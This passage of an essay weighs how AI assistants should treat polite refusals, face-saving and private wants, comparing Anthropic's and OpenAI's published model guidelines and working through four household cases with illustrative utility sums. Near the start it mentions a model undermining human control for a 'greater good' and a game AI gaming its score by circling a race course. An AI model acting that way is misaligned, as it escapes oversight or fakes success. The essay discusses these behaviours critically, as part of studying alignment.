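Revealed preferences reflect both the private value u and the sanction cost c, so they can't guide an assistant meant to serve only u.

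### The arguments for each position

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the best case for doing what users say. It points out that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Similarly, a company that trained its assistant to discount polite words would be deciding, for millions of people, when they mean what they say.

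A comment on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* reports a safety argument for obedience. A model with long-term goals of its own may conclude that it must undermine human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only carries out its current instructions has less reason to.

Gabriel argues against having AI obey instructions literally, using the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also mentions an AI system that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going around in circles without finishing the race. Following people's intentions avoids such literalism, but those intentions can be misinformed or harmful.

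The case for serving private wants goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they "really desire." An assistant that infers wants can act when nobody has time to give instructions, and it could spare a user from keeping up appearances in front of a machine. But the inference rests on assumptions that behavior can't confirm, and some private wants are malicious. Also, a user whose family will punish her for an act gets u − c from it, so an assistant that maximizes u alone may leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

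An assistant can correct some of these mistakes by considering what a person would choose on reflection. For one of the Riyadh husbands, it could aim at the choice he would have made if he had known what his neighbors thought. Gabriel sees two difficulties with this approach. First, nobody can observe what a person would want if she were informed and rational, so the assistant has to estimate this by adjusting what it does observe. Second, as David Hume argued, perfect information and reasoning are compatible with any goal, including revenge. A guest might also think carefully about ritual refusal and decide she likes it.

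Gabriel's examples of what makes a life go well include health and security, but also social relationships and a sense of self-worth. People save face partly to protect their relationships and self-worth, so an assistant that aims at the user's interests can't assume it should favor what she privately wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, under standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter, rather than try to match a person's preferences. Matching preferences makes sense only if they are complete, don't change, and don't depend on the context or on other people. The guest prefers to decline at the table and to eat in the kitchen, so an assistant won't find a single preference to match.

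I find no better account of what an assistant may do with a secret.

 

An assistant can use a theory of preference to infer what a user wants, but its role also comes with rules about confidences. People expect a good interpreter or family lawyer to ask about delicate matters in private and not to contradict a client in front of her relatives. Relying on such rules is harder for an assistant because people disagree about what a good assistant is, particularly in households where an elder speaks for everyone. There has been no general negotiation to settle the standards, and for now the companies that build assistants write them.

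### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes it as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things for Claude to consider when it helps a user:

| Consideration | Meaning | Example |
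|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the user is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several |
| Final goals | The purpose behind the request | While fixing one bug, Claude should point out others |
| Background desiderata | Standards the user might never think to mention | Claude should keep to the programming language in use |
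| Autonomy | The user's right to decide about her own life | Claude may object to a way of fixing a bug, but should then try to do it her way |
| Wellbeing | The user's long-term flourishing | If the user fears being fired, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it |

Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also consider it a fault to ask unnecessary questions during simple tasks. Reliance on Claude is acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes, though it may keep its opinion to itself.

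OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just their specific instructions, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant social norms.

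The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to face. In it, OpenAI warns that a model fails people if it follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. GPT should therefore consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. If she might regret sending an angry email, GPT can mention that, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as one she has made.

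The two companies thus agree on most of the important points. Both want the assistant to look for the goal behind the user's words, distrust its own guesses and leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz sees a difference in method, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue, so the forum comment's claim that OpenAI's models just follow orders seems too simple, at least for the current Spec.

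Both documents describe aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar concession about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Face produces hard cases because an assistant can't always both follow social norms and strengthen a person's ability to choose for herself, as when a woman's household expects her to eat after the men.

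### Four cases

The positions are easier to compare on particular requests:

- **A modest refusal.** An assistant offers to prepare the figures for a new employee's report, and she answers, "Oh no, I couldn't trouble you."
- **An insult.** A man's cousin has mocked him in a group chat. He asks for a reply that will frighten the cousin, although he has just told the assistant that, left to himself, he would ignore it.
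- **A family bargain.** A woman's AI agent is negotiating to buy her uncle's car in a family chat. She has written there, "Whatever Uncle thinks is fair," but has told the agent privately that she can't pay more than $6,000. He is asking for $7,000.
- **A dangerous wish.** A wife tells her family that she is happy at home. Privately, she wants to move to another city, and her husband would hurt her if he found out.

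Each position leads roughly to these answers:

| | Modest refusal | Insult | Family bargain | Dangerous wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user says | Drop the offer | Write the threat | Pay $7,000 or stop at $6,000, depending on which words count | Help only if she asks |
| Serve the private want | Prepare the figures | Advise silence | Push the price down | Start looking for apartments |
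| Serve what the user would endorse on reflection | Find out whether she would like help | Point out the consequences and suggest waiting | Ask what family peace is worth to her | Help her think through the risks |
| Follow an assistant's role | Offer once more | Refuse the threat and suggest another reply | Bargain discreetly and honestly | Help in private and keep the secret |

### Offering a second time

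Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the employee's refusal is ritual. Helping her is worth 2 if it is, and preparing the figures against a sincere refusal costs 5, because she may want to learn the work herself and will find that the assistant ignored her. Doing nothing counts as 0. Overriding her refusal is then worth

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

The assistant should therefore not go ahead, even though it is probably right about what she wants. If it makes a second offer that she can easily decline, a sincere refuser loses only 0.5 through the interruption:

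0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +1.0

Overriding a refusal beats doing nothing only if the probability that the refusal is ritual is above 71 percent, while a second offer beats doing nothing above 20 percent. The choice between overriding and making a second offer depends little on the exact numbers. If the penalty for overriding a sincere refusal were only 2, overriding would be worth 0.4, still less than a second offer. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly told the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions as appropriate.

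The calculation assumes that every polite refuser accepts the second offer and that asking costs her nothing, but a question can itself threaten face. "Are you just being polite?" in front of colleagues forces her to admit that she was. If this embarrassment costs a polite refuser 3, she ends up at 2 − 3 = −1 even if she gets the help, and asking is worth

0.6 × (−1) − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.8

which is as bad as overriding her. Asking is worthwhile only if it costs a polite refuser less than about 1.7. The assistant could say, "I have the figures open anyway. Shall I add them, or would you rather do it?" She can then accept without admitting that she wanted help all along.

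The assistant also has to know when to stop offering. If nine in ten polite refusers accept a second offer, a second refusal lowers the probability that the person is just being polite from 60 to 13 percent, and the assistant should drop the subject. If the person's custom is to refuse twice, so that only half of polite refusers accept the second offer, the probability falls only to 43 percent, and a third offer could still be worthwhile.

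An assistant might base these probabilities on a user's nationality, assigning 80 percent to people from one country and 15 percent to people from another. If it could only override or do nothing, it would override the first group's refusals, and one in five of those people would have meant "no." If it can make a second offer, it has little reason to treat the groups differently. By the assistant's own estimates, asking the second group as well lowers expected utility by only 0.125 per refusal, and it protects anyone the stereotype misdescribes.

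The 0.6 is an invented figure, and people may not bother with ritual refusals when they talk to software. TaarofBench scores replies against a custom, so it doesn't measure the true rate. An assistant also needs a value judgment about how much worse it is to ignore a sincere "no" than to leave a wish unmet. The companies' emphasis on autonomy favors treating it as much worse.

Second offers could also entrench the custom of polite refusal, since users would learn that they can safely keep saying no at first. An assistant that took every refusal literally would tend to weaken the custom, which would relieve people who find it tiresome and disappoint those who enjoy it. The user can settle this for herself by telling the assistant that her "no" means no, without changing how she responds to offers from other people.

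### A threat he would rather not send

The man with the insulting cousin wants to ignore the insult, but his brothers have seen it. Suppose his options have these values:

| Reply | Private value (u) | Sanction cost (c) | u − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Silence | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| A firm reply without a threat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user asks for a threat because it seems better than silence. An assistant that served only his private want would recommend silence and leave him to face his brothers. If it considers both the want and the sanction, it can suggest a firm reply, which he may not have thought of. This is a good reason to estimate wants and sanctions separately, even when the user can't escape the sanction.

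He may also be wrong about his brothers. If he would lose only 1 by staying silent, silence would be his best choice. The assistant can ask whether his brothers really expect a threat, since men in Florida seemed to think their peers were more ready to fight than they themselves were. But the researchers in Riyadh polled the men in the room before correcting anyone's beliefs, and the assistant hasn't polled his family, so it shouldn't assure him that nobody will mind.

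The cousin's safety is reason enough for the assistant to refuse to write the threat, whatever the man privately wants. Gabriel argues that an AI system shouldn't automatically count preferences about how others behave, or a wish to see them suffer. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, and they want it to give weight to the interests of people who aren't its users.

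If the man wanted a merely rude reply, OpenAI's treatment of the angry email would fit better. The assistant could mention that he might regret sending the reply and then write it. Refusing would be paternalistic, because he has to live among these relatives and knows his standing with them better than the assistant does. A bluff that nobody would take seriously falls in between, and people with the same facts could reasonably disagree about it.

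An assistant used by millions can also change the norm. If it writes threats on request, men will see more insults answered with threats and have more reason to think others expect this of them. If it steers everyone toward calm replies, the company that runs it will be weakening a code of honor without the agreement of the people who follow it. Some of them may live where the police offer little protection and a reputation for retaliating is still useful. Refusing to write real threats while letting users choose any other reply seems the best compromise, but this is a value judgment that a survey couldn't settle.

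### Bargaining in front of relatives

The woman buying the car told her uncle "Whatever Uncle thinks is fair" to be polite, but she meant the $6,000 limit she gave her agent as an instruction. An agent that treats both as instructions will spend more than she can afford.

Suppose saving $1,000 is worth 2 to her and having the family see her haggle is worth −3. Haggling in the family chat is then worth −1. If only her uncle sees it, and his mild displeasure is worth −0.5 to her, haggling is worth 1.5. So the agent should check with her privately, then move the discussion out of the family chat. It should check first because she may have reasons to pay more that it doesn't know about, such as an old favor, and she can't easily take back a message once her uncle has read it.

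If a user approves the message her agent sends to haggle, she is still responsible for haggling, and her relatives may blame her for it. The computer in the experiment by Bernheim and colleagues did relieve people of responsibility, but it acted on its own.

Under Anthropic's rules, the agent doesn't have to reveal her price limit, but it can't invent a cheaper car elsewhere. Ritual phrases are harder to judge. If the uncle says, "Take it, it's yours," the agent should recognize the courtesy and reply that she couldn't possibly accept. Askell and Carlsmith require Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, and a phrase both sides know is a formality is arguably no more a sincere assertion than "Dear" at the top of a letter. Praising a disliked gift is different because the giver is supposed to believe the praise. The formality could also deceive someone in the chat who doesn't know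 the custom.

The agent could also remark, in front of the aunts, that such a generous uncle would surely take $5,000. This might work, because he would lose face by refusing. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* includes being "non-manipulative" among the forms of honesty that Anthropic wants from Claude, and using a man's fear of shame to get a discount seems manipulative. Some families would regard such a remark as ordinary teasing, so the agent should at least leave the remark to his niece.

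### A wish that must stay hidden

For the wife who wants to leave, even a gentle question can be dangerous. Suppose the assistant asks on the family tablet whether she would like to see apartments in another city. If help is worth 2 to her, being found out costs 200, and there is a 2 percent chance that her husband sees the message, the expected loss is

0.02 × 200 = 4

The question does more harm than good, even if the assistant is certain of what she wants. The assistant should wait until she raises the subject in a setting she considers safe, and then help her. It also shouldn't contact anyone on her behalf without her consent, except perhaps in an emergency, because she probably knows better than the assistant what would provoke her husband.

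Mowshowitz summarizes several new pages in the Model Spec on how GPT should use a person's history. It should adapt to what it knows without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information, and when possible it should use that knowledge silently or naturally. But even if an assistant never mentions what it knows, its recommendations can reveal it. If a woman confides in the assistant about her marriage and it begins recommending apartments or divorce lawyers on an account she shares with her husband, he can guess what she told it. What she tells it in private should therefore not affect what it shows where others can see it.

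The husband may also ask the assistant directly whether his wife has been planning to leave. A loyal friend of hers would lie to him, and many people would think that was right. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to withhold information but almost never to lie. Withholding protects her only if the assistant does it consistently, for example by never discussing one user's conversations with another. If it answers "no" for wives who have no such plans, declining to answer for the others gives their secret away.

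Her case is also an objection to inferring private wants at all. A method that separates u from c estimates what a frightened person is trying to hide. If the developer stores the result, anyone with her password may be able to read it. The citizens Kuran describes, who kept quiet about their governments before 1989, would have had good reason to fear the police seeing such a record. Developers should therefore avoid inferring or storing sensitive wants that a task doesn't require, even if this makes the assistant less helpful to people who have nothing to fear.

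### Which recommendations depend on values

Better evidence could change some of this advice, but each recommendation also contains a judgment that evidence can't replace:

| Recommendation | Facts that could change it | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Make a second offer | How often people refuse an assistant out of politeness, and how much asking embarrasses them | How bad it is to ignore a sincere "no" |
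| Make it regardless of nationality | How well nationality predicts the custom | Whether equal treatment is worth a small loss |
| Refuse to write a threat | How often such messages lead to violence | How much a user's standing counts against another person's safety |
| Bargain out of relatives' sight | Whether relatives blame a user for her agent's words | Which courtesies an honest agent may use |
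| Keep dangerous wishes out of shared settings and stored profiles | How often other people see them | How much help is worth giving up for safety |

The companies' own values can be challenged. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls Anthropic's constitution "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it centers on individual privacy, self-determination and wellbeing. The criticism is partly fair in the case of the car. The buyer may care about peace in her family as much as about $1,000, and an assistant that saw her relatives only as obstacles to her real wishes would misunderstand her.

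It is weaker in the wife's case, because treating her family as the decision-maker would leave the decision to her husband. A developer also cannot fix the problem by assigning users the values of their culture, since people may not share the values they see around them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate the standards. That negotiation must also deal with face. At a public meeting, because her husband is in the room, the wife might say that a good assistant should tell husbands what their wives are planning. The organizers would need to let her answer in secret.
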